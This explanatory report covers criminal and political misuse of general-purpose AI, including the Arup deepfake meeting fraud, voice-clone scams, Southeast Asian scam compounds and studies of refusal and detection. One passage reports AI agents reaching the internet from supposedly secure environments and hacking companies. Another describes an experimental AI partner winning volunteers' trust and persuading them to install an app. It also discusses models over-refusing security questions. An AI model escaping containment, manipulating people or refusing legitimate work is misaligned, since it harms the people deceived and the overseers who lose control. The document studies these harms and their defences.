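# AI in crime and political influence: how general-purpose systems are misused, and what has been tried against it

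## What dual use means for general-purpose AI

A technology is dual-use when the same capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physics led to power stations and the atomic bomb. Encryption protects a hospital's records, and extortionists use it to lock hospitals out of them. General-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task rather than the single job a specialized system is built for, are dual-use across an unusually wide range of everyday work. A system that drafts letters, translates, speaks and draws for ordinary users can also help somebody impersonate a relative, defraud a company, harass a classmate or mislead voters.

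A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, for instance to search the web or to write and run a program. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers it acquires in training) anyone can download, so that people can run it outside its maker's control. A deepfake is video, an image or sound made or altered with AI that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice.

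### Older dual-use goods and the kitchen-knife objection

The term "dual use" is older than general-purpose AI, and people use it in conflicting ways. US export rules apply it to items that have civil uses as well as military or terrorist ones. Biologists apply it to research that others could misuse to threaten public health or security, such as the 2012 experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Others use it loosely for any technology with good and bad uses. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, find this loose sense too broad because it covers kitchen knives. Kitchen knives account for at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as one possible test.

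American policy used a similarly narrow definition. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of dual use for AI and borrowed the wording of a 2023 executive order, since revoked, which covered serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Using a cloned voice to cheat one family out of its savings falls well short of that. The capabilities behind everyday fraud and fakery are dual use only in the loose sense, so the kitchen-knife objection needs an answer.

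*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) surveyed researchers who work on text-producing software. One respondent called the question about negative effects ridiculous and compared the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. The paper grants that people can misuse anything, but replies that academics should still ask how their work affects society. That seems right as ethics, but it does not explain how a language model differs from a hammer. Grinbaum and Adomaitis come closer to explaining this. They argue that language models work across many contexts, which makes misuse harder to foresee, and imitate human speech and behaviour well enough to make impersonation a particular risk. Another difference may be that software can repeat a task as often as its user likes, without a person carrying out each repetition.

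Screening buyers is also harder for general-purpose AI than for machine tools, where an export official can ask who is buying the tool and where it will go. By late 2025 at least 700 million people a week used the leading AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). For ordinary work such as translation and letter-writing, they all use much the same product. Some developers reserve certain cybersecurity and biology products for vetted organisations, but this is the exception. Outsiders also have trouble inferring what someone wants a general model for, because it is easy to move from one job to another. Hickey (2024) makes this point about armies in *The GPT Dilemma*, and it applies to fraudsters too.

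### One voice, two callers

People with motor neurone disease often lose the ability to speak. If recordings of their earlier speech exist, software can learn their voice and use it to read out whatever they type, so a father can still talk to his children in his own voice. A caller who poses as a relative relies on the same capability to turn a recording and typed text into speech in a particular person's voice.

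A patient might type "It's me, I'm at the hospital, please ring me back" into voice-cloning software, and a fraudster might type the same sentence to open a request for money. The voice recording they supply and the resulting sound file could also be identical. The two uses differ in facts outside the software, namely whether the owner of the voice agreed and who the listener believes is calling.

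Other capabilities also have both helpful and harmful uses. A refugee can use translation to read a letter from the landlord, and a fraudster can use it to write to victims in a language he does not speak. Image editing can remove a stranger from a holiday photograph, but "nudify" apps use it to turn a schoolgirl's portrait into a fake nude. In an experiment with 2,190 people, summarised by Bengio and colleagues, short conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. A propagandist can use the same persuasive skill to spread such theories.

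Developers have tried to sort requests by apparent intent, training models to answer the innocent ones and refuse the malicious ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this broke down at OpenAI. The company's o3 model refused a technical question when the wording hinted at harm but answered it in full when the wording was neutral, although both versions asked for the same information. The paper's remedy is to judge the safety of the model's answer rather than the user's apparent intent. In training, the reward for each reply is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so a plainly unsafe reply gets no reward however useful it is. This should help most when the content itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon. It can do much less about text that is harmless until someone uses it to deceive, such as a polite letter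 in Spanish.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models tell such requests apart. It gave 20 models 115 sets of prompts, each presenting one underlying task in an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Models often failed to stay safe across all three versions, and rewording an ambiguous request could change the answer from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 did better when a set counted as safe only if all three answers were safe. The exact rankings deserve some caution, since GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and both were among the models tested.

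Refusing every request that looks risky does not solve the problem either. Bengio and colleagues give the example of computer security, where a model that declines every question about attacks also refuses questions that network defenders need answered.

### Four ways AI can change an offence

Fraud, blackmail, doctored photographs and propaganda are older than AI. AI can lower their cost, improve their quality, increase their scale, or make them possible for people who lack the necessary skill or language.

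Bengio and colleagues note that many tools for making fake content are free or cheap, and that their users can stay anonymous. How much the low price helps an offender depends on what the offence cost before. Propagandists often spend more on getting a text in front of readers than on writing it, and in those cases free writing removes only the smaller part of the cost.

There is a good deal of laboratory evidence on the quality of AI-generated content. In one study in the same report, people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after talking with it for five minutes. In another, listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Outputs that combine video, sound and text seem easier to detect than text or sound alone. Written fraud may have changed first. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023) already treated scam letters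 in clumsy English as a thing of the past.

The evidence falls furthest short of intuition on the question of scale. One person can write only so many letters or keep up so many conversations in a day, and software loosens that limit. But extra messages produce extra victims only if they reach people and some of those people believe them. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their systems, they found little evidence that people shared the output widely. By one industry estimate, only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is also classified as AI-made. That figure could be too low, because detection of AI-made material is unreliable.

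For some offences, AI's most important effect may be that more people can commit them. Making a convincing fake nude once took some skill with Photoshop. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues observe in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that once somebody has adapted an open-weight image model for this purpose and shared it, people with no expertise can use it. Underground markets also sell ready-made AI hacking tools, which reduce the skill an attacker needs.

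Different people benefit from different capabilities. A gang that already employs native speakers gains little from translation but perhaps a lot from working at scale, while a teenager who wants to humiliate one classmate has no use for scale.

### Marginal effect

The marginal effect of AI is the difference it makes compared with what the same person could have done without it. A report that a fraudster used AI does not show that AI made the fraud possible or made it worse.

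Suppose a man telephones 100 grandparents and poses as a grandchild in trouble, a trick that needs no AI. He deceives three of them in his own voice, or five with cloned voices. A tally of AI frauds would list all five cases because every victim heard a clone, but the marginal effect of the software is two. If the software also let him make 1,000 calls in the same time with the same rate of success, he would deceive 50 people and the marginal effect would be 47. If he would never have tried without the software, the marginal effect would include every victim. These figures are invented, but they show that the marginal effect depends on facts about the offender that news stories seldom contain.

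In an experiment with 8,221 people, cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points compared with reading nothing. Genuine covert propaganda written by humans raised it by 23 points. The AI text had a large effect, but it was no more persuasive than the material propagandists already had, so any advantage would have to come from cost, scale or access.

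Kapoor and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure for open-weight models, under the name "marginal risk". An analyst:

- names the threat and who would carry it out
- describes the risk that exists without the models
- describes the defences that exist already
- looks for evidence of added risk
- asks how easily new defences could meet that added risk
- states the assumptions and uncertainties

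They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. When they applied the steps to two threats themselves, they found that fabricated sexual images posed considerable added risk, because the models could depict specific people, ran on ordinary laptops, and had already caused documented harm. The added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the new ones too.

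That second verdict dates from early 2024 and is less reliable now. In the final of a later competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can use such a system too, so its marginal effect on crime is still uncertain, but the 2024 rating needs to be re-examined before it is used again.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues warn that if evaluators compare each new model only with the last one, every step may look acceptable while the total risk climbs. Comparing each model with what a person can do without AI avoids this. An "uplift study" does roughly that by giving the same task to people with a model and to people with, say, only an internet connection. For fraud or manipulation, such a study is hard to run realistically without deceiving or harming somebody.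 Even for open-weight models, where the idea has had the most attention, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported in November that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

### The expert assessment in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest expert review of these questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. On crime, it finds that the harms of AI-made content are well documented but their frequency and severity are poorly measured, partly because embarrassed victims and institutions keep quiet. On political and commercial manipulation, it finds that AI systems are at least as persuasive as non-expert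 humans in experiments, and that people use them for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. On hacking, it reports strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI, but leaves open whether this has made attacks more frequent or severe.

Bengio and colleagues think AI very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data) and deepfake fraud. They judge its contribution to the theft of data and credentials to be limited and probably secondary to other factors, though some attackers would probably not have acted without it. A rise in recorded attacks can also reflect better detection. They write that AI has so far mostly sped up or enlarged existing methods of attack and created few new ones. Much of the evidence on hacking comes from AI developers and security firms, which see the most of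 it but also have products to sell.

The report identified no real-world cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people, but that finding is now out of date. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Because these were the developers' own agents, the episode is better evidence of what the tools can do than of what criminals do with them. In July 2026, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a *Preliminary Report* with a blunter central warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

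### Three questions for every case

With the overall numbers this weak, much depends on single cases, and each one raises the same three questions.

1. What did AI do in it?
2. What difference did AI make?
3. What stopped the misuse, or failed to?

The first is a question of fact, and investigators can often settle it from recordings, account logs or the offender's files. The second asks about the marginal effect, which requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI system. Often the best available answer is a judgement about which of cost, quality, scale and access changed. The third concerns more than the AI system. A model's refusals matter less when an offender can run an open-weight copy at home, and a clerk can defeat a voice clone without recognising it by calling the supposed director back on a known number.

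## The fake video meeting at Arup and fraud by impersonation

Arup is a London-based engineering firm with about 18,000 staff. In January 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to criminals after a video meeting in which every other participant was fake. Long before deepfakes existed, criminals posed as company bosses, usually by email or telephone, to order payments. The Arup fraud also began with an email, which the employee distrusted until the video meeting reassured him.

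### From the first email to the last transfer

The most detailed official account is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply from the city's security secretary to a legislator in June 2024. An email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at Arup's UK head office invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* dates this first message to mid-January.

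In the meeting the employee saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, the supposed officer spent most of the time telling him where to send money, then ended the meeting in a hurry. The fraudsters sent further instructions by instant message, and police said they also used email and one-to-one video calls to seem more credible. Over about a week the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Fortune (2024) reported that he discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time police heard of the fraud on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

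Police believe the fraudsters downloaded public video and audio of the people they imitated, including YouTube clips, and used them to generate the meeting in advance. The employee was watching a recording, so nobody on the screen could have answered a question. Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) adds that the criminals faked signatures as well as voices and images, so they probably also used forged documents. They did not break into the company's systems. In the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning that the criminals used technology to manipulate people.

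Much less is publicly known about the suspects and the money. Police had made no arrests when Arup came forward as the victim in May 2024, according to Building Design's *Cyber attack believed to have originated in Hong Kong*. That December, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ21* counted three deepfake frauds since January and mentioned arrests in only one, an unrelated dating and cryptocurrency fraud. Arup (2024) put the cost of the incident, including associated expenses, at £25.4 million, roughly £5 million more than HK$200 million was worth at the time. Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting* reports that the following year's accounts described the matter as resolved and included no exceptional item for it. That could mean Arup recovered some money, or only that it had no further costs to record.

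### Why the meeting overcame his doubts

The employee was right to doubt the email, but the people who sent it had also arranged the meeting that seemed to confirm it independently. Each extra face on the call probably made the request more convincing, since several colleagues treating it as normal are more reassuring than one. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan said in the South China Morning Post's *‘Everyone looked real’* that fraudsters in earlier cases had used one-on-one video calls.

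Impersonating a senior officer mattered too. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the cybercrime bureau, said that subordinates generally do not interrupt their superiors, and that a boss who claims to be swamped and leaves straight after giving orders allows no time for questions. This behaviour also hid the main weakness of a recording, its inability to respond.

The Arup case provides better evidence than most frauds that AI helped the fraudsters do something they could not have done without it. The email alone had left the employee suspicious, so the fraud would plausibly have failed without the video. A skilled human mimic might also have persuaded him by telephone, but could not have shown him several of his colleagues on video. AI seems to have made the deception more convincing but done little to increase its scale, since the fraudsters spent at least a week on one company.

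The same method worked again in May 2024, when an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and sent almost HK$4 million to a local account. Police believe the fake was again made from altered public footage.

### How software imitates a voice or a face

Developers train a voice-cloning system on recordings of many speakers, and it learns how text relates to sound and how voices differ. A user then supplies a sample of one person's voice. The system extracts that voice's distinguishing features, such as pitch, accent and rhythm, and applies them as it turns typed text into speech. The sample can be short because the system has already learned most of what it needs to produce speech. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the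 voices of 220 speakers, each from recorded answers to two prompts. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant cloning from $5 a month.

To imitate a face, the software uses photographs and footage to model how a person looks from different angles and with different expressions. It can lay that face over another performer's movements, or change the lips in an existing video to fit new speech. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* describes one design, the generative adversarial network, in which one part produces fakes and a second part tries to tell them from genuine material. Training continues until the second part no longer can. More footage generally gives a better likeness, so executives who appear in filmed talks and interviews are easier to imitate.

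A fake prepared in advance is also easier to make than a live one, because its makers can throw away bad takes. After the fraud, Greig tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took him about 45 minutes, and he did not find the result very convincing.

### The call to Ferrari

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition, asked the executive to sign a non-disclosure agreement and urged discretion. The number and profile picture were unfamiliar. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the episode for what happened next. Ferrari declined to comment.

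A live call followed, in a voice that reproduced Vigna's southern Italian accent. The caller said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency-hedge transaction. The executive became suspicious and then began to notice a slightly mechanical intonation. He apologised and said he needed to identify the caller. When he asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

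Almost any question would have exposed the recording at Arup. This caller could hold a conversation, so the executive needed a question whose answer was not in an interview, a company biography or a stolen address book. He could ask it without first deciding whether the voice was genuine, because if it was, answering would have taken Vigna a few seconds.

Companies cannot count on every employee to think of such a question, or to dare to ask the chief executive. The Ferrari executive knew Vigna well enough to discuss books with him, but a junior clerk who has never met the finance director has no shared memory to ask about and needs a verification procedure instead.

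### The family-emergency call

In the version aimed at households, a caller poses as the target's child or grandchild and claims to have had an accident or been arrested or kidnapped. A second person often takes over as the lawyer, police officer or kidnapper and asks for the money. The cloned voice may be needed for only a few frightened sentences, and crying or a bad line can explain anything that sounds wrong.

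Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, described such a call to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023. She heard sobbing that she believed was her teenage daughter's. Then a man threatened the girl and demanded $1 million, later lowering the demand to $50,000. While DeStefano kept him talking, people around her confirmed that her daughter was safe, and she paid nothing.

DeStefano was certain she had heard her daughter's voice. Her certainty is weaker evidence of cloning than it may seem, because fake kidnappers used to convince parents by having an accomplice scream or cry down the line. Without a recording, investigators can rarely tell a good clone from a frightened parent's mistake, so it is hard to say how many of these calls involve AI or how much AI adds to their success.

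### Whether listeners can recognise a clone

Barrington and colleagues tested 604 people in two experiments. In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" for 83% of pairs. The figure was 100% when both clips were genuine and 11% when they came from two different people with similar voices.

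The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Both rates are better than the 50% expected from guessing, but too low for screening calls reliably. If one in every 1,000 calls from a familiar-sounding relative were a clone, a listener this accurate would wrongly suspect about 330 of the 999 genuine callers and would still miss the clone two times in five.

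In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners were even less able to tell cloned voices from real ones. They cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each and played single sentences to groups of 50 listeners. In one experiment, listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. In another, which also included generic AI voices that imitated nobody in particular, they labelled 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and only about 40% of the generic voices as human. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have made the real speakers sound less human than they would on the telephone.

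A little practice does not seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers judge sentences before and after about 12 minutes of listening to voices labelled "human" or "AI". Their judgements were poor both times and improved only minimally, although their brain activity differed more between the two kinds of speech after training. A longer course might turn that difference into better judgements, but a short staff briefing probably would not. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (June 2026) found that participants classified both faces and voices significantly better than chance. The small advantage that Barrington and colleagues measured therefore still appears in some tests, depending on the tool, the recordings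 and the task.

Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to prolong the conversation. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The researchers could not separate the effect of spontaneous speech from that of length, and call for a larger test. A longer conversation also gives a fraudster more time to persuade the victim.

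None of these experiments reproduces a call from a relative. Lavan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used unfamiliar voices. A mother knows her son's voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, which should help her spot a fake. But the volunteers were listening for fakes with nothing at stake, while the mother thinks her son is in hospital. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

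### Calling back, second signatures and frozen accounts

Since people cannot reliably identify fake voices by ear, the more promising checks are those that work however good the fake is. The simplest is to call back on a known number, which Hong Kong police recommend for any request for money that arrives by video or audio recording. They also suggest asking a person on video to turn their head and watching for distortions, but this is likely to become less effective as the software improves. The Arup employee uncovered the fraud by contacting head office, and doing so a week earlier would probably have prevented it.

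Fraudsters try to make victims feel that they are not allowed to make this call. The Arup email described the transactions as confidential, and the Ferrari messages asked for a non-disclosure agreement. In May 2026 fraudsters in Singapore sent a businessman a confidentiality agreement for a fake government video meeting and took more than S$4.9 million from him, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026). A call-back rule therefore needs to cover secret and urgent payments above all, and requests from the most senior people.

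Many companies also require two people to approve a large payment. This helps only if the second person checks the request separately. Police said the fraudsters had also told other Arup employees to attend the meeting, and a second approver who has watched the same fake adds little protection. Arup says it reviewed its governance and processes after the fraud but has given few details about which controls failed. The case for both safeguards rests more on incidents like these and common sense than on measured results.

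A quick response can recover the money even after a fraud succeeds. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a fraud very similar to Arup's. On 24 March 2025 the finance director of a multinational received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer. A fake lawyer had him sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the next day he joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of the chief executive. On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to a local company account that the fraudsters controlled, and they moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong. A day later they asked for another US$1.4 million. He became suspicious and alerted his bank, HSBC, which notified the police. By 28 March officers in the two cities had secured the full amount.

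That recovery was possible because the fraudsters' greed gave the victim a second chance to notice, and because the money was still in bank accounts that police could reach. The quality of the deepfake made no difference. Accounts opened or lent by accomplices are a weak point in frauds of this kind, with or without AI. In *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts*, Ma reports a two-week crackdown on people who ran such accounts. In the largest case, a company director had sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the chief executive. Cryptocurrency removes some of this protection because no bank handles the transfer. According to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine*, the largest fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million, after criminals used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance to redirect transfers of virtual assets.

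### Consent checks and refunds

Companies that sell voice cloning could stop some frauds earlier by checking that the speaker has agreed to be cloned. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six such products in 2025. Four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of confirming consent and only asked users to tick a box saying that they had the right to clone the voice. A stricter check, such as having the speaker read out a statement, would deter casual users, but determined ones can still use free open-source software such as GPT-SoVITS, which needs little computing power. Yang and colleagues used it to make their clones.

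Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost equally, which gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. According to early figures from the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, firms returned just under 90% of the money lost in the cases it covered.

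Under the rule, a family that paid a scammer who cloned a grandchild's voice does not have to prove that AI was involved. The rule covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would not refund a company of Arup's size, and it does not cover money sent abroad. The high refund rate does not show whether the rule prevents fraud, because banks may block more suspicious payments now that they bear the loss, but customers may take less care because they expect a refund.

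## The scam compounds of Southeast Asia and automated deception

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia are closed sites, such as converted casinos or purpose-built blocks of offices and dormitories, where criminal groups house workers who defraud strangers online. The workers target thousands of people at once, mostly by text message, and go after their personal savings, whereas whoever robbed Arup spent at least a week on a single company. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Poppy McPherson reported for Reuters that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates 2025 losses from scams of all kinds at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand.

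### Who runs the compounds and who works in them

The syndicates behind the compounds are mostly of Chinese origin. Compound managers provide offices, food and lodging for several "online investment companies" and arrange protection from local authorities. The companies have human-resources departments and training courses, and some have software teams that include AI specialists.

As many as 300,000 people work in scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to AsiaOne's *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). Some took the job knowingly, but recruiters tricked many others. Duncan Okindo, a young Kenyan, accepted what he believed was a customer-service job in Bangkok. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), he says kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him to KK Park, a heavily guarded compound on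 Myanmar's border with Thailand, where he spent four months. By late 2025, trafficking victims in scam centres came from nearly 80 countries, up from 66 early that year, according to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026).

Managers threaten workers who miss their quotas, and inflated charges for basic amenities keep them in debt. One insider told Gressel and colleagues about a bill for "breathing seaside air".

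### From the first message to the fake investment

In romance baiting, the compounds' best-known fraud, scammers build a false friendship or romance over weeks and then draw the victim into a fake investment. Many people call it "pig butchering", a name that Gressel and colleagues avoid because it dehumanises the victims. They divide the fraud into three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker.

In the Hook stage, a worker sends a text that seems to have reached the wrong number, or starts a chat from a dating profile registered under a bought identity. The worker uses the first few conversations to learn the target's age, job, family situation and investment experience. Workers drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts. They move the others to an encrypted app, where the social media company can no longer see the conversation.

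In the Line stage, workers build trust through weeks of daily messages. One survivor posed as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask much about the industry and she would not seem to be after their money. Workers bring up investments gradually, as friendly advice.

Once the victim trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over for the Sinker stage. The victim joins a fake trading platform, which scammers can buy for a little over $200. It shows early profits, which the victim can often withdraw, and the victim then deposits larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, the scammers demand invented fees or freeze the account. Trafficked workers have also told INTERPOL that managers tell them to turn to sexual blackmail if the investment story fails, sometimes with images altered by AI.

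In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages. The researchers reconstructed the division's structure from floor plans sketched by survivors and figures that its HR staff confirmed. In their abstract, they apply the figure to scam labour in general, describing 87% of it as systematised conversation that could readily be automated. One division is weak evidence for an industry-wide figure, and its junior staff also did other work, such as registering accounts. The general division of labour is better supported, since insiders from many compounds also said that junior workers handled scripted chat and senior ones handled the final extraction.

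### Where AI enters the work

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. They found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so this is not a rate for the whole industry, but AI use is unlikely to be rare.

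AI helps most in the Line stage. Workers use it to write replies to victims' messages, rewrite their own drafts in a particular style (such as "upper-class professional"), and translate in both directions. Brief video calls with a swapped face reassure victims who want to see the person they have been writing to. In the Hook stage, some groups had begun to use AI to vary their opening messages, and a few were testing systems that let one worker answer several people at once. Nobody described a Line stage that ran without people, and senior staff still handled the Sinker stage.

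Some compounds also buy software built for this kind of work. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. KT Smart Translation covers more than 100 languages through services that include ChatGPT and Google Translate, and it lets Chinese-speaking overseers read every chat in Chinese. It also has a role-play chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that users can supply with knowledge about a profession. A worker could then pose as an engineer instead of having to choose a profession that nobody asks about.

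The other set, sold by the company 007TG, included a program that managed chats on 15 platforms, sent automated replies and checked whether a colleague had already contacted the same target. A companion product, CloudSeven, monitored employees' screens and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. Di Girolamo worked mainly from source code and the sellers' material, which are better evidence of what the tools could do than of how often anyone used each feature. The news agency AP, which collaborated on the research, notes that the software also has legitimate uses. The sellers marketed it to Chinese businesses that wanted customers abroad.

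Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil from India to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed online as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella. In *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026), AP's main report, he says he chatted with more than 100 people at a time and had four days to make each of them fall in love. His records list some 50,000 targets in a single month, though most of them presumably never paid anything. The targets were in at least 17 countries and included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey.

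The compounds used scripts, quotas and copied messages before ChatGPT became their main writing tool in 2024, so AI did not create this industry. AI's clearest contribution is that it lets workers write in languages they don't know. A Malayalam speaker could not have courted people in 17 countries from a script alone. AI probably also increased the number of conversations each worker could keep up, although nobody has published a before-and-after count.

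Video seems harder to automate, since even a face-swapped call needs a performer. In late October 2026, a recruiter on Telegram offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model to work from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. in Pakistan, and also sought a "real model" in Vietnam for "European love stories". Such advertisements typically seek attractive women for video calls in romance scams, according to *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026).

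### INTERPOL's claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable

In March 2026 INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The full assessment calls this an estimate and cites Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency and sells tracing tools. Jacqueline Burns Koven, Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, had explained the numbers to a US Senate committee two months earlier. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) compares scams that had paid Chinese AI vendors in cryptocurrency with scams that had no visible payments of this kind. The vendors sold face-swap software, deepfake tools and language models. Scams with such payments took in $3.2 million on average, and the others $719,000.

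The ratio is indeed about 4.5, but it compares revenue, which INTERPOL misreported as profit. The group of scams that supposedly don't use AI must also include some that do, since Burns Koven says many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels.

A more serious problem is that rich, well-organised gangs buy more of everything. According to the same testimony, scams that use phishing kits are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. A phishing kit is unlikely to make a gang 688 times as productive. Large professional operations are probably more likely to buy these kits and accounts, and the same may be true of AI services. Burns Koven also found that scams linked to AI vendors received nine times as many transfers a day, and takes this as a sign that AI helps criminals manage more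 victims, but a bigger staff would produce the same pattern.

INTERPOL also warns that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud schemes. Its example comes from an Anthropic threat report, but the steps it lists, such as stealing credentials and setting a ransom, belong to extortion by hackers rather than romance baiting. UNODC (2024) reported that deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups in Southeast Asia rose by more than 600% in the first half of 2024. This widely repeated figure counts mentions on monitored online platforms, so it measures advertising and discussion and is weak evidence of how many people deepfakes deceived.

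### A week of messages from a human and an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could handle the Line stage alone. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. They did not mention that one partner was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-4o in support. Both partners followed a plan drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

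Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished. The AI partner persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) to install the app, and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also gave the AI higher scores on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007; a gap at least this large would be very unlikely if the two partners were equally trusted). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection, and was not statistically significant for reliability. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. One described it as a very good listener, and another called its company "almost addictive".

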